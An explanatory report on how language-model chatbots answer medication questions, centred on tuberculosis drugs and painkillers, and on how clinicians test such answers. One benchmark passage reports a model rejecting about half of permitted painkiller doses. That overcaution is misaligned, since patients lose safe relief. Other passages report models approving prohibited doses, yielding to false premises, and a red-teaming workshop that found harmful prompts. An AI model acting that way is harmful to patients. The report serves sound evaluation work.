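Models usually link common brand names to the right drug, but their replies don't always give the patient both names. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) compared how models name three psychiatric medicines when the person asking is a clinician, a caregiver or the patient. Among replies that named the antidepressant sertraline, 35.3% of those to patients and 16.5% of those to clinicians included its brand name, Zoloft. Most of these also gave the generic name. But for lisdexamfetamine, 134 of 406 replies to patients (33%) used only the brand name, Vyvanse, compared with 8% of replies to clinicians.

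Replies about painkillers should give both the brand and generic names so that nobody takes the same drug twice, even though a familiar brand name alone may be easier for a patient to understand.

Local drug names are harder for models to identify because their training data contains less text about them. An Argentine patient may write "Tafirol", a common local brand of acetaminophen. Another patient may say she takes Rifinah without knowing that this combined tablet contains isoniazid as well as rifampicin. If the model fails to identify one of these products, it can't apply the lower acetaminophen limit.

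A language model may guess what an unfamiliar drug is from parts of its name. *What's in a Name?* (2026) tested models with invented drug names containing the prefixes or endings of real drug families. It examined 70 replies that treated an invented drug as real, and about 79% contained facts about real drugs, often because the model took the invented name for another name or brand of an existing medicine. The sample excludes replies that correctly rejected the name, so it doesn't show how often models accept invented drugs as real. *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?* (2025) found that models also rely too heavily on names to identify the ingredients of Chinese medicines.

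Guessing how a drug should be used from its name is risky even with real tuberculosis drugs. Rifampicin and rifapentine belong to the same family and share many interactions, so a guess would often be right. But a model that gave the same advice about meals for both would be wrong, because only rifapentine is best taken with food.

### Spelling, wording and language

Spelling mistakes in a question seem to have little effect on a model's accuracy. *BioPulse-QA* (2026) added typing errors to questions about drug labels, and none of the four models' scores changed. Rewording the questions changed three models' scores by 0.02 or less on a scale from 0 to 1, but lowered the score of OpenAI's o1 from 0.91 to 0.825. On questions about clinical guidelines, rewording raised one model's score by 0.15 and lowered another's by 0.07. Some of this variation is probably chance, because scores moved in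 both directions and the test used only a subset of questions.

The *BioPulse-QA* result offers little reassurance about typing errors that produce another valid sentence. "Drnk" can only mean "drink", but a missing "no" reverses a sentence's meaning, and a missing zero turns 500 mg into 50 mg.

There is less evidence about other languages. The tuberculosis chatbot's English and Spanish prompts differed too much in content to provide such evidence. Everyday expressions are one likely source of error. In Latin America, "¿Puedo tomar con estas pastillas?" usually means "Can I drink alcohol with these tablets?" A model that read "tomar" as taking a medicine might reply about swallowing the tablets with water and not mention alcohol.

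### What patients leave out and misread

Even a model without these weaknesses needs the right information from the patient, who then has to understand and use the answer. Bean, Payne and colleagues tested this exchange in a randomised study led by the University of Oxford, *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, February 2026). They gave each of 1,298 adults in the UK one or two of ten medical scenarios, such as a sudden, severe headache. Participants had to decide what to do, from staying at home to calling an ambulance, and name the conditions that might explain the symptoms.

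Three doctors had agreed on the right course of action for each scenario, and four others had listed the relevant conditions. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use GPT-4o, Llama 3, Command R+ or any method they would normally use at home, which for most was an internet search or their own knowledge. Each group produced 600 responses.

When given the full scenarios directly, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in fewer than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in fewer than 44.2%. They did no better than the control group at choosing an action, and the control group had about 1.8 times their odds of naming a relevant condition.

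Part of the loss came from incomplete first messages. In 16 of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, the first message gave only part of the information the model needed. In seven of those 16, the person mentioned more symptoms later, sometimes because the model asked. Tuberculosis patients also leave out important details. Fewer than one in ten of the Korean questions about tuberculosis medicines named a drug.

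The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66% to 73% of conversations, but participants included one in their final answers only about half as often. On average, a model suggested 2.21 conditions per conversation, and 34% of these suggestions were correct. Participants had to choose among them and did only slightly better, with 38.7% of their final suggestions correct. One participant trusted the model because it "seemed pretty confident".

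Several people also limited what they learned by relying on narrow questions, such as whether a symptom could be due to stress. A tuberculosis patient who asks "Is my urine dark because of the rifampicin?" may get a short "yes" even if their liver is failing.

Small differences in wording sometimes had serious results. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar messages. One received advice to seek emergency care, and the other to lie down in a dark room. This was the most extreme case the researchers noticed, so it doesn't show how often such contradictions happen.

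The study is a limited guide to medication advice in late 2026. It took place between August and October 2024, with models that companies have since replaced, and participants read about symptoms instead of having them. None of the tasks involved choosing a dose. People who describe a headache badly may still be able to ask, "Can I take Tylenol with isoniazid?" But participants had all the relevant facts in front of them, whereas a real patient may not mention that her cold remedy contains acetaminophen because she doesn't know it does.

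The problem didn't appear when another language model replaced the participants and played the patient. This simulated patient named a relevant condition in 60.7% of cases, and its scores on the different scenarios were unrelated to those of real people. A developer who tests a tuberculosis chatbot only on simulated patients could therefore miss many important failures.

### The man who replaced salt with bromide

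A chatbot's answer can also be correct for a purpose the patient didn't have in mind. *A Case of Bromism Influenced by Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Eichenberger, Thielke and Van Buskirk, 2025) describes a 60-year-old man who worried about the harms of table salt (sodium chloride). According to BOOM's *Study Links ChatGPT Diet Advice To Rare Case Of Bromide Toxicity*, he asked ChatGPT how to remove chloride from his diet, then replaced it with sodium bromide for three months. Live Science's *Man sought diet advice from ChatGPT and ended up with dangerous 'bromism'* reports that he bought the bromide online and ended up in an emergency department with paranoia and hallucinations.

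Bromide is chemically similar to chloride and can replace it in some cleaning products, but it is poisonous as a food because it builds up in the body and disrupts the nervous system. A chemist and a man planning his meals could both ask "What can replace chloride?" and need opposite answers.

The man's doctors never saw his conversation with ChatGPT, so nobody knows what it told him. When they put a similar question to ChatGPT 3.5, an older version, the reply included bromide and a note that context mattered, but no specific health warning and no question about why they wanted to know. ChatGPT could therefore have given him the idea, but he may also have asked about something else or ignored a warning. In 2025 an OpenAI spokesperson said the company was training its products to encourage users to seek professional advice, according to Live Science's *Diagnostic dilemma*.

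A tuberculosis patient who has run out of tablets might ask a chatbot which antibiotics are similar to rifampicin. Rifaximin is a good answer chemically, but the gut absorbs almost none of it, so it can't treat an infection in the lungs. The chatbot would need to ask whether he is studying the drugs or trying to replace his own.

### What newer models do better

Typing errors and common drug names are now minor causes of wrong answers, and a false belief in a patient's first message seems less dangerous than it used to be. The figures from Chen and colleagues and from Joy and Farhan probably overstate this improvement, because one test asked the model for an explanation based on a false premise, while the other asked it to judge a belief.

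False information in a prompt is a serious problem even for models with excellent medical knowledge. Gemini 3.1 Pro had the highest accuracy on Zhou and colleagues' original questions, at 83.5%, but adding a false sentence overturned 65.0% of its correct answers. GPT-5.4 had a similar accuracy of 81.3% and lost 36.1% of its correct answers, so a high score on a medical exam is a poor predictor of how a model will respond to false information.

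More reasoning before the reply slightly reduced the failure rates of GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 but raised that of the smaller Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite from 37.5% to 54.0%. A warning that the context might be false lowered the failure rate by 10 to 14 percentage points in the three models tested. On a set of especially hard questions, web search cut Gemini 3.1 Pro's failure rate from 81.5% to 16.1%, but Flash-Lite still failed 40.7% of the time with the same tools.

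Negation errors persist in GPT-5.6 Luna and Claude Sonnet 5, the newest models in any of these studies. Stronger models released since then may make fewer of them. Missing information is harder to overcome, even for a stronger model, because the model can't account for a cold remedy the patient hasn't mentioned unless it asks what else she is taking.

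## How clinicians test medication answers, and what the tests have found

A chatbot can answer most medication questions well and still sometimes repeat a false limit or overlook a cold remedy. A clinician who tries a few questions and likes the replies therefore learns little about how often it fails. Researchers have run larger tests of chatbot answers about tuberculosis, painkillers, pregnancy and common prescription drugs, but each test's design limits the conclusions it supports.

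### What a sound test needs

Test questions should come from patients, in their own words. *TBAid* (2026) tested a tuberculosis chatbot on 120 questions that its developers had written, drawing on official question-and-answer sheets. Such questions are probably clearer than the ones patients send, which seldom name a drug. *Effectiveness of ChatGPT, Google Gemini, and Microsoft Copilot* (Pornwattanakavee, Leelakanok and colleagues, 2025) instead gave the chatbots 76 unchanged questions that people in Thailand had posted on forums and social media.

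Testers should settle the correct answers before they read any replies. Otherwise they may accept a chatbot's acetaminophen limit because the reply is fluent, and they can usually find a source that agrees with it. The Thai pharmacists looked up their answers in drug references first. Xiao, Liao and colleagues (2026) went further in *Clinical accuracy, safety, triage, and test-retest consistency of general-purpose large language models*, which used 150 questions about breathing and lung disease. For each question, a panel of doctors listed the points a full answer needed, the warning signs it had to mention and the errors that could harm someone, and they didn't change these lists after the chatbots replied. Testers setting a similar standard for acetaminophen with isoniazid would have to decide in advance whether a limit of 4 g a day counts as an error, since official sources differ.

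Raters should not know which chatbot wrote an answer, and at least two of them should mark it independently. Using more than one rater matters most for safety, because raters often disagree about it, and a single rater's mark depends partly on who that rater is. Researchers measure agreement with kappa, which is 0 when raters agree no more often than chance and 1 when they always agree. In *Evaluating Frontline Health Workers’ Responses to Patient Inquiries* (2026), a study in Nigeria, clinicians' kappa for safety was 0.44 to 0.50, lower than for the other qualities they marked.

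Clinicians need to score severity of harm separately from accuracy, because an answer that is right except for the acetaminophen limit might lose only one mark for accuracy yet could put a patient in hospital. Giving the wrong year for the discovery of rifampicin is also an error, but a harmless one. To catch omissions, clinicians also need a checklist of the warnings and questions they expect in an answer.

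Finally, testers should ask each question more than once. Models usually generate text with some randomness, so two patients who send the same message can get different advice. Xiao and colleagues asked every question twice, in separate conversations. The two answers were clinically consistent for 94.0% of questions with ChatGPT-5.5 but only 84.7% with Grok 4.1, whose answers changed in a way that mattered for about 23 of the 150 questions.

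Two attempts are too few to reliably find a rare fault. If a chatbot gives the wrong limit in one conversation out of ten, a tester who asks once will miss the fault 90% of the time, and a tester who asks five times will miss it 59% of the time. A tester needs 29 attempts for a 95% chance of seeing it.

### How averages hide dangerous answers

Four perfect answers and one wholly wrong one average 4.2 out of 5. In a longer test, one wrong answer is even harder to notice from the average. If 99 answers are perfect and one is wholly wrong, the average is 4.96.

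Cornelison, Axon and colleagues (2025), in *Accuracy and Safety of ChatGPT-3.5*, asked an old, free version of ChatGPT, whose training data ended in January 2022, about 87 over-the-counter medicines. The median safety score was 5 on a five-point scale, and the average works out at 4.7. But eight answers (9%) failed to mention important situations in which a pregnant woman should avoid the medicine.

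The choice of what to measure can also hide danger. *PatientAgentBench* (2026) had ten models talk to simulated patients in 1,200 scenarios, and used other models to grade the conversations. Nearly all the conversations passed on helpfulness, so that score alone would have made the models look much the same, but their clinical safety varied substantially.

A better test report would state how many questions the testers asked and how many answers were unsafe, and would describe the worst answers.

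### How many safe answers are enough

Even a test with no unsafe answers leaves some doubt, and simple arithmetic shows how much. Suppose a chatbot answers a share *p* of questions unsafely. If the questions are independent, the chance that it answers *n* of them safely in a row is (1 − *p*)^*n*. To find the highest unsafe rate that is still plausible at 95% confidence, set this chance to 5% and solve for *p*:

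*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

For five questions, *p* is about 0.45, so a chatbot that gave unsafe answers 45% of the time would still pass the test about once in 20 attempts.

| Safe answers, with no failures | Highest unsafe rate still plausible |
|---|---|
| 5 | 45% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 100 | 3.0% |
| 299 | just under 1% |
| 2,995 | just under 0.1% |

The accuracy scores for the Argentine tuberculosis chatbot came from five questions, so even perfect scores would have been weak evidence of safety. A clinic needs 299 answers, all of them safe, to rule out an unsafe rate of 1%. Even that may not be enough for a busy service, since a 1% rate would mean ten unsafe answers in every thousand.

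The formula also assumes that the testers drew their questions at random from those patients ask. Safe answers to 299 questions about headaches do not show that a model will answer safely about linezolid and cold remedies. Rewording one question 299 times does not produce 299 independent trials, because a model that gets the first version right will probably get most of the others right.

### Unsafe answers to patients' questions

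In *Large language models provide unsafe answers to patient-posed medical questions*, Draelos, Afreen and colleagues (2025) put 222 questions to four chatbots (Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash, GPT-4o and Llama 3.1), mostly between September and December 2024. A few answers came from Llama 3.0 instead. All the questions asked for advice, such as "How do I get rid of my headache?", and they covered general medicine, children's health and women's health. Doctors graded the 888 answers without knowing which chatbot had written them. They called an answer unsafe if any part of it could harm a patient who acted on it.

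Claude gave the fewest unsafe answers (5.0%) and GPT-4o the most (13.5%), slightly more than Llama (13.1%). The doctors found a problem, dangerous or not, in 21.6% of Claude's answers and 43.2% of Llama's. GPT-4o's answers were no safer than Llama's even though their average mark was higher (3.75 out of 5, compared with 3.38).

The most common fault was failing to ask the patient for more information. The chatbots almost always answered right away, but the doctors counted not asking as a fault only when it led to a poor answer. For example, Gemini suggested potassium-rich foods to someone who wanted to lower their blood pressure quickly, without asking about kidney disease or certain medicines, either of which could make those foods dangerous. A chatbot makes the same mistake when it gives the general acetaminophen limit without asking whether the person takes isoniazid.

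Some answers also reassured people too broadly. Llama told a user that most pain medicines are safe while breastfeeding, but opioids can slow an infant's breathing.

The study's main weakness is that only one doctor marked each answer. A stricter or more lenient group of doctors could have produced quite different rates. But the same doctor marked all four chatbots' answers to a given question, so a strict doctor was strict with all of them. This makes the ranking of the chatbots more reliable than the rates. With 222 questions, the rates are also subject to chance. Claude's 5.0% is compatible with a true rate of roughly 3% to 9%, and GPT-4o's 13.5% with roughly 10% to 19%.

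The questions came from search-engine suggestions and used correct grammar, so they may differ from what people write to a chatbot. No doctors answered the same questions, so the study doesn't measure how often doctors give unsafe answers. It is plausible, as Draelos and colleagues believe, that this rate is far below 5%, because doctors know their patients and can see their records.

Xiao and colleagues tested the chatbots in July 2026, so their lung study gives more recent figures. It also has a stronger design, with two blinded specialists marking every answer. In the first round, each chatbot gave 150 answers. Major safety errors appeared in 5 of ChatGPT-5.5's answers (3.3%), 9 of Gemini 3.5 Flash's (6.0%) and 15 of Grok 4.1's (10.0%).

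The two tests used different questions and different definitions of an unsafe answer, so the slightly better figures may not mean that chatbots have improved since 2024. A third of the lung questions described emergencies, far more than a chatbot would normally receive, so the error rates might be lower in ordinary use. The figures do show that popular chatbots still made serious errors in mid-2026.

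### Doses of acetaminophen and ibuprofen

*Can I Take Another Dose?* (Kousar, Han and colleagues, 2026) describes the test closest to a tuberculosis patient's question about painkillers. The test has 230 questions about acetaminophen and ibuprofen, 145 of them from Reddit. Two people independently compared each question with the product labels and agreed on 222 questions. In the final set, the labels permitted the dose in 74 questions and prohibited it in 114. The other 42 lacked information needed for a decision, such as the time of the last dose, or called for clinical judgement.

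The researchers asked eight models every question five times and took each model's commonest answer. The results for five of them show how little overall accuracy reveals:

| Model | Released | Correct overall | Prohibited doses approved | Unclear cases recognised |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 2024 | 44.8% | 60.5% | 7.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 2024 | 54.3% | 48.2% | 9.5% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 2024 | 53.0% | 14.0% | 57.1% |
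| GPT-5.4-mini | 2026 | 62.2% | 22.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 2026 | 54.8% | 14.9% | 78.6% |

GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.6-terra were almost equally accurate, but GPT-4o-mini approved more than three times as many prohibited doses. In one case, it approved taking 2,000 mg of acetaminophen twice a day. The daily total of 4,000 mg matched the general maximum, but each dose was twice the most anyone should take at one time.

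GPT-5.6-terra was instead too cautious. It approved only 51.4% of the doses that the labels permit, so many people with a headache would have gone without a painkiller they could safely take. A test has to count rejections of permitted doses as well as approvals of prohibited ones, because a program that answered "no" to every question would never approve a prohibited dose and would still be right 49.6% of the time.

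Repeating the questions also showed that a model's consistency can greatly overstate its accuracy. GPT-5.6-terra gave its most common answer in 93.6% of runs, but that answer was right for only 54.8% of questions.

These figures don't directly measure injuries. The benchmark's limit for Tylenol Extra Strength is 3,000 mg a day, so a model that applied the general 4,000 mg maximum would lose marks for advice that many official sources support. The test also treats a slight excess the same as a massive overdose. Models had to choose one of three labels and give a short explanation, whereas in an ordinary chat they might have added a useful warning.

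For tuberculosis patients, the most important gap is that the test left out interactions with prescription drugs, so a model could score 100% without accounting for isoniazid. Giving the models the label information improved their accuracy but sometimes made them overlook details missing from a question, and a question may not mention that the patient takes tuberculosis tablets.

### Severe harm, and how much of it comes from omissions

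*First, do NOHARM* (Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues, 2025; latest version mid-2026) is the most thorough attempt to measure harm. The researchers started with 100 cases in which a primary care doctor at Stanford had written to a specialist for advice, and changed details to protect patients' privacy. They then made ten variants of each case by altering facts that should not affect the advice. The originals and variants together made 1,100 tasks across ten specialties.

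For each case, the researchers listed actions a doctor might take, such as ordering a blood test or starting a drug. Three doctors independently rated each of the 4,249 actions from 1 to 9, with ratings near 9 meaning the doctor should take the action. Leaving out an action rated near 9 counted as an error of omission, and recommending one rated near 1 counted as an error of commission. An error counted as severe only if all three doctors rated it severe.

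In one case, a woman with advanced skin cancer had had a serious reaction to the drug nivolumab but wanted to continue taking it. GPT-5.5 advised her not to have the next dose and to contact her cancer specialist. Gemini 2.5 Pro, an older model, suggested giving the drug again slowly, with other medicines to reduce the reaction. Both answers could sound reasonable to the patient, so the test needed specialists to decide in advance which actions were dangerous.

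Twenty notable models and four medical search tools built on language models gave advice with the potential for severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases. The search tools did best. More than 80% of the severe errors were omissions, so a test only for false or dangerous statements would have missed most of them.

Wu and colleagues also calculated what would happen if the doctor did nothing, and found potential for severe harm in 37% of cases, a higher rate than for any of the models. The comparison matters for tuberculosis patients who have nobody to ask at the weekend, because a chatbot that avoided stating wrong limits by never replying would also fail to tell a patient with yellow eyes to stop the tablets.

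The rates measure potential harm, on the assumption that a doctor would follow the advice exactly and add nothing. The marking was also strict, and actions that the model implied but did not state often counted as omissions. Many omissions concerned counselling and follow-up. A doctor may provide these out of habit, but a patient at home can't, so omissions may matter more in a chatbot for patients. However, the cases were difficult ones written by doctors, so the rates do not apply to simple questions such as whether a patient can eat cheese.

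The 1,100 tasks also provide less evidence than their number suggests, because variants of the same case tend to succeed or fail together. Wu and colleagues report a correlation of 0.5 to 0.85 within cases. By the usual formula for clustered samples, the 1,100 tasks are equivalent to about 116 to 183 independent ones. The researchers' margins of error account for this.

In a randomised part of the study, 101 doctors wrote treatment plans with and without AI. Access to GPT-5.4 in April 2026 improved their plans, but the doctors often left out good recommendations from the model. A treatment supporter who edits a chatbot's draft could also remove a useful warning, so a test of the whole service should mark both the draft and the message the patient receives.

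*IatroBench* (2026) supports the emphasis on omissions. Its average harm score for GPT-5.2 was 1.13 for omissions and 0.09 for harmful advice. But harmful advice still matters. *MedRealMM* (2026) compared replies from 19 models with those doctors had given in Chinese online consultations. Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 covered more of the desirable points than the doctors, but the doctors scored higher because they made fewer of the errors that lost marks. A model that adds advice to avoid omissions may therefore make more mistakes.

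### Tests with tuberculosis questions

In February 2024, De Vito, Colpani and colleagues asked ChatGPT 90 questions about tuberculosis for their ChatGTB study, published in 2025. They call the model both GPT-4 and GPT-4o in the paper, but it must have been GPT-4, because OpenAI did not release GPT-4o until May 2024. Doctors rated the answers for accuracy on a six-point scale, and 79 of the 90 scored 5 or 6.

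The two least accurate answers, which scored 3, were about drug treatment for resistant tuberculosis. In both, the model gave outdated regimens and did not suggest checking current guidelines or asking an expert, although it recommended seeking medical advice in 58 of its 90 answers. An outdated regimen can also lead to wrong advice about food and cold remedies.

The model did better on basic questions than on specialist ones. But different doctors marked the two sets of answers, so some of the difference could come from stricter marking of the specialist answers.

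De Vito and colleagues also scored completeness, but not harm. One of the two answers they scored least complete was to a patient who had finished treatment, was still coughing and breathless, and asked whether the disease had returned. If the missing part was advice to get tested, the omission could have delayed treatment. Readers can't tell from a completeness score alone whether an answer left out such advice or only background information.

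Ngiam, Koh and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial intelligence for TB education and counselling*, tested a counselling assistant based on GPT-4 that drew on tuberculosis guidelines. The researchers used a modified Delphi process, which seeks agreement among experts, usually over several rounds. In this process, 91 experts from around the world judged the assistant's answers to 39 questions that patients and caregivers often ask. They found the answers accurate overall and the advice generally safe. However, the assistant sometimes gave outdated information, including an old definition of multidrug-resistant tuberculosis, and it confused tests for infection with tests for active disease.

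This is encouraging, and far more experts took part than in most such tests. But "generally safe" does not specify how often answers are unsafe. Even if all 39 answers had been faultless, the true unsafe rate could plausibly be as high as 7.4%. A process that seeks agreement may also give too little weight to a single expert who notices a danger the others missed, such as a wrong dose. Testers should investigate that expert's objection before averaging the experts' judgments.

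### Pregnancy and common drugs

The pregnancy study by Cornelison and colleagues shows the value of counting omissions, but its method had weaknesses. The researchers told ChatGPT-3.5 they were health professionals, asked about each medicine only once and knew that a chatbot had written the answers. Their two groups of raters agreed so little on safety (kappa 0.25) that they needed discussion and a fifth reviewer to settle many scores.

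One of the eight critical omissions was the failure to mention that taking acetaminophen late in pregnancy might close a blood vessel that the fetus needs before birth. This danger is better known from ibuprofen and similar drugs, and a different panel might have judged the omission less serious. The 9% rate comes from a very old model, but newer chatbots have also left out pregnancy warnings.

Pornwattanakavee and colleagues tested GPT-4o, Google Gemini and Microsoft Copilot in March 2025. On questions about pregnancy and breastfeeding, all three gave one answer that the pharmacists rated high-risk. The chatbots failed to recommend contraception to people taking medicines that clearly required it. A patient who takes rifampicin and the contraceptive pill needs a related warning.

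Only about half of ChatGPT's answers in Thai were fully correct. The researchers suspect that slang, local brand names and a shortage of Thai medical sources contributed, although they didn't ask the same questions in English. A test in English is therefore a poor guide to how a chatbot will answer patients in other languages.

Search-engine chatbots can look up drug information, but they also make mistakes. According to BMJ Group's *Don’t rely on AI chatbots for accurate, safe drug information, patients warned* (2024), researchers asked a pre-October 2024 version of Bing Copilot ten questions about each of the 50 most prescribed drugs in the US. Of the 484 answers they could compare with a drug reference, 126 (26%) did not fully match it and 16 contradicted it completely. The answers were 77% complete on average, but only 23% complete for the question about what to consider when taking the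 drug. That question is the most likely to need a warning about alcohol, other medicines or liver disease.

In this study, seven experts rated the possible harm from Copilot's answers as severe or fatal in 22% of cases. They saw only 20 answers, which the researchers had picked because they looked inaccurate, incomplete or risky, so nobody can work out from this sample how often Copilot gives dangerous answers overall. The 22% must also refer to individual ratings, since 22% of 20 answers is not a whole number. The experts rated the likelihood of harm separately, which was good practice, and considered it high in only 3% of cases.

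### Failures that do not come back

Some testers deliberately search for dangerous answers, which is called red-teaming. *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare* (Balazadeh, Cooper and colleagues, 2025) describes a workshop in August 2024 where 46 clinicians and computer scientists tried realistic medical requests on GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash, Llama 3 and Mistral 7B. They found 32 prompts that led to potentially harmful answers.

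Two to four months later, the organisers entered the prompts again. The same fault appeared in 27 of 37 attempts (73%) on the model that had originally failed and in 62 of 103 attempts (60%) on other models. GPT-4o produced 4 of 14 faults first found in other models, while Gemini produced 16 of 22.

The ten faults that disappeared may have done so because a company had updated its model, or because the model happened to produce different words. A single retry isn't enough to tell which. If a patient reports a wrong acetaminophen limit and the developer gets a correct answer on the next try, the fault may still be there. The developer should repeat the question many times, with the full prompt and conversation the patient had.

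Other faults persist. When the Thai pharmacists repeated 19 of their questions after one, seven and 14 days, the wrong answers stayed wrong. In *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations*, GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Pro reproduced 48.4% of 7,010 mistakes from simulated consultations. The share was 72.8% for medication safety, compared with 2.9% for advice about lifestyle and other non-drug treatment. These figures are approximate because another model judged whether each mistake had recurred, but they suggest that drug errors may be harder to eliminate than most.

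Red-teaming cannot show how often a chatbot fails, because participants report only the failures. The workshop's 32 prompts could have come from 50 attempts or 500. Red-teaming is still a good way to find dangerous questions for a later test that also counts safe answers.

### Automated grading and its critics

A thorough test soon becomes too much work for clinicians. Two raters marking five answers to each of 299 questions have to give 2,990 marks in total, and they would have to start again whenever the developer changed the model or the prompt. Many researchers therefore use a second language model to grade the answers.

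The best-known example is HealthBench, which OpenAI introduced in 2025. According to *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026), 262 doctors who had practised in 60 countries helped build its 5,000 conversations and 48,562 marking criteria. Each criterion either adds points for good behaviour, such as asking a necessary question, or subtracts them for bad behaviour, such as giving dangerous advice. GPT-4.1 checks each reply against the criteria. *EvidenceAgentBench* (2026) notes that GPT-4.1 agreed with doctors almost as well as doctors agreed with one another.

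That standard is low if the doctors often disagree. In *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026), 94.1% of the cases each had judgements from only two doctors, so most disagreements were ties. About 82% of the variation remained unexplained after the analysis accounted for which doctor judged and which criterion they applied.

Draelos and colleagues object, more seriously, that HealthBench subtracts points for unsafe advice only if a doctor listed that advice beforehand, while the possible errors are almost unlimited. Few doctors would think to write a criterion against telling a patient to take *more* than 4 g of acetaminophen a day. A reply that said this might still lose marks for failing to state the correct maximum, but no more than a reply that didn't mention a maximum at all.

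*ClinConsensus* (2026) points out that good points in a reply can also make up for dangerous ones in its score. Suppose a reply about acetaminophen and isoniazid can earn 25 points for asking about other medicines, explaining the risk to the liver and listing the warning signs, and can lose 10 for giving too high a limit. A reply that does all of these things scores 15 out of 25, or 60%, which happens to equal the best overall score any model achieved when HealthBench appeared. ClinConsensus gives no credit to a reply that covers too few of its criteria, but a thorough answer with one potentially fatal dose could still earn credit. It would be safer to fail any reply that gives a dose above the safe limit, however good the rest of it is.

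Other criticisms concern the scoring. *GAPS* (2025) objects that doctors set the weight of each criterion without a clear link to medical evidence. *MeditronFO* (2026) found that the same OpenAI model scored 6.9 points higher on the full test and 11.6 points higher on the hardest questions when Gemma-4-31B replaced GPT-4.1 as the grader. Scores from different graders are therefore not comparable. *Reasoning LLMs in the Medical Domain* (2025) adds that performance on HealthBench drops by a third in the worst case, so an average score again hides the worst answers, which matter most.

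Automated grading can still be useful. Wu and colleagues checked their grader against 1,410 judgements by three doctors. Its agreement with the doctors (kappa 0.804) was slightly higher than the doctors' agreement with one another (0.784). It probably did well because it only had to match a reply to a list of actions that specialists had already rated. Automated grading is less dependable when the model must decide what counts as a mistake. In *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations*, medical experts checked 299 of the cases that models had identified and written up, and confirmed only 215.

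For a tuberculosis chatbot, an automated grader could check thousands of replies to see whether they state the acetaminophen limit and ask about other medicines. Clinicians could then read every reply that the grader marked as failing and a random sample of those it passed. They would need the sample to find errors that the grader misses because it makes the same mistakes as the chatbot.

### Results for the newest models

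Published health tests of the newest models rely mostly on automated grading, and they do not show steady progress. In *HealthBench-Psych* (2026), which uses the mental health conversations from HealthBench, Claude Fable 5 scored 0.591 and its predecessor, Claude Opus 5, scored 0.620. The difference is small, but chance would not readily explain it. A newer model can be slightly worse at one kind of health conversation even if it is better at most other tasks.

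Another test shows clearer improvement. *Can AI Agents Synthesize Scientific Conclusions in Health?* (2026) asks models to reach the conclusions of recent systematic reviews, which combine the results of many studies. The best model at the benchmark's launch scored 0.337 on a scale from 0 to 1 that combines the accuracy and completeness of a model's facts. In September 2026, the best score was 0.411, achieved by GPT-6.1-sol. Summarising research is much harder than stating a dose, so the low score does not mean that most of the model's medication answers are wrong.

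Neither test measures whether a model gives the right limit to someone on isoniazid. The most recent model in the acetaminophen and ibuprofen test, GPT-5.6-terra, approved prohibited doses 14.9% of the time, but later models may have a different rate. A clinic that wants to use a newer model should test it with the clinic's own prompt and its patients' questions, and repeat the test after every update.

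## Checks before an answer reaches the patient

The reversed acetaminophen limit was easiest to catch before any patient asked a question, when it was still one sentence in a prompt. Once a model has received that prompt, it can repeat the error in many replies, each worded differently.

### Reviewing the prompt and repeating the same questions

A pharmacist should read every sample answer in a prompt as if it were about to go to a patient, because the model may copy any of them. Ordinary proofreading can miss a missing "no", since readers tend to see the sentence they expect. It would be better to write down what a patient following each answer would do. For the faulty example, the note would read "takes more than 4 g a day, with no upper limit", which is obviously wrong. It would also expose the reply about coffee below a question about paracetamol. This might take an hour or two for a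 prompt of a few pages, and someone has to repeat it whenever the examples change.

Developers can't tell how a model will use a prompt just by reading it, so they also need regression tests, which are fixed questions with correct answers settled in advance. They rerun these tests after every change to the prompt, the documents or the model. KNCV, a tuberculosis foundation in the Netherlands, prepared 35 such questions for a chatbot it piloted in 2024 with the technology company Dimagi. Its tuberculosis experts approved an answer to each question. A similar project cost about $0.33 per conversation, so running all 35 questions once would cost about $12.

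One of KNCV's two automatic scores for the chatbot's answers, semantic similarity, measures how close an answer's meaning is to that of the approved answer. The average was 0.93 out of 1. But KNCV treats this score only as a sign that an answer is on topic, not that it is correct. "You must take more than 4 grams" and "You must not take more than 4 grams" differ by one word, so the wrong instruction might score almost as well as the right one.

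The other measure, faithfulness, is the share of an answer's claims that a model can find support for in the chatbot's source document. It averaged 0.82. The reversed limit would fail this check if the document contained the correct limit. But a true statement also fails if the document doesn't mention it, as happened with the claim that coughing up blood is a common symptom of tuberculosis. Testers may overlook a dangerous error among many harmless failures.

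A test for acetaminophen therefore needs its own pass rule. Suppose the test patient weighs 60 kg, takes isoniazid and rifampicin, and asks in Spanish how much paracetamol she can take in a day. A reply passes only if it gives a maximum of 3 g or less from all products combined and contains no instruction to take more than some amount. "Debe tomar más de 4 gramos" ("you must take more than 4 grams") fails on both counts. Restoring the missing "no" changes the meaning to "you must not take more than 4 grams", which still fails because it allows 4 g. A test that only searched for "4 gramos" would pass both sentences.

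The test can still miss the fault if the model usually ignores the bad example and gives the limit it learned in training. Repeating the question many times makes this less likely, but the test could still miss a rare error. Some test questions should closely match the wording of the sample questions, because the model is most likely to copy the samples then. The pharmacist's reading is still necessary because the pharmacist can find the faulty sentence even if the model never repeats it during testing.

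### Approved answers and restricted sources

A menu-based chatbot like the Korean one sends only approved text, so it can't copy errors from a prompt. Baek and colleagues drew the Korean chatbot's content from national guidelines, WHO material and patient leaflets. The chatbot doesn't diagnose or recommend treatment. An approved answer can still contain a mistake, but once someone corrects it, every later patient receives the corrected version.

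A menu of fixed answers is less flexible. When Baek and colleagues asked patients what they needed, 35% of the responses concerned advice about side effects, compared with 21.7% for general information about tuberculosis. Fixed text suits general information better. A patient who has taken a cold remedy, feels sick and wants to know whether to take her tablets may not find a menu option that fits. The study examined what patients and staff needed and did not count wrong answers, so it doesn't show how much safer a menu is.

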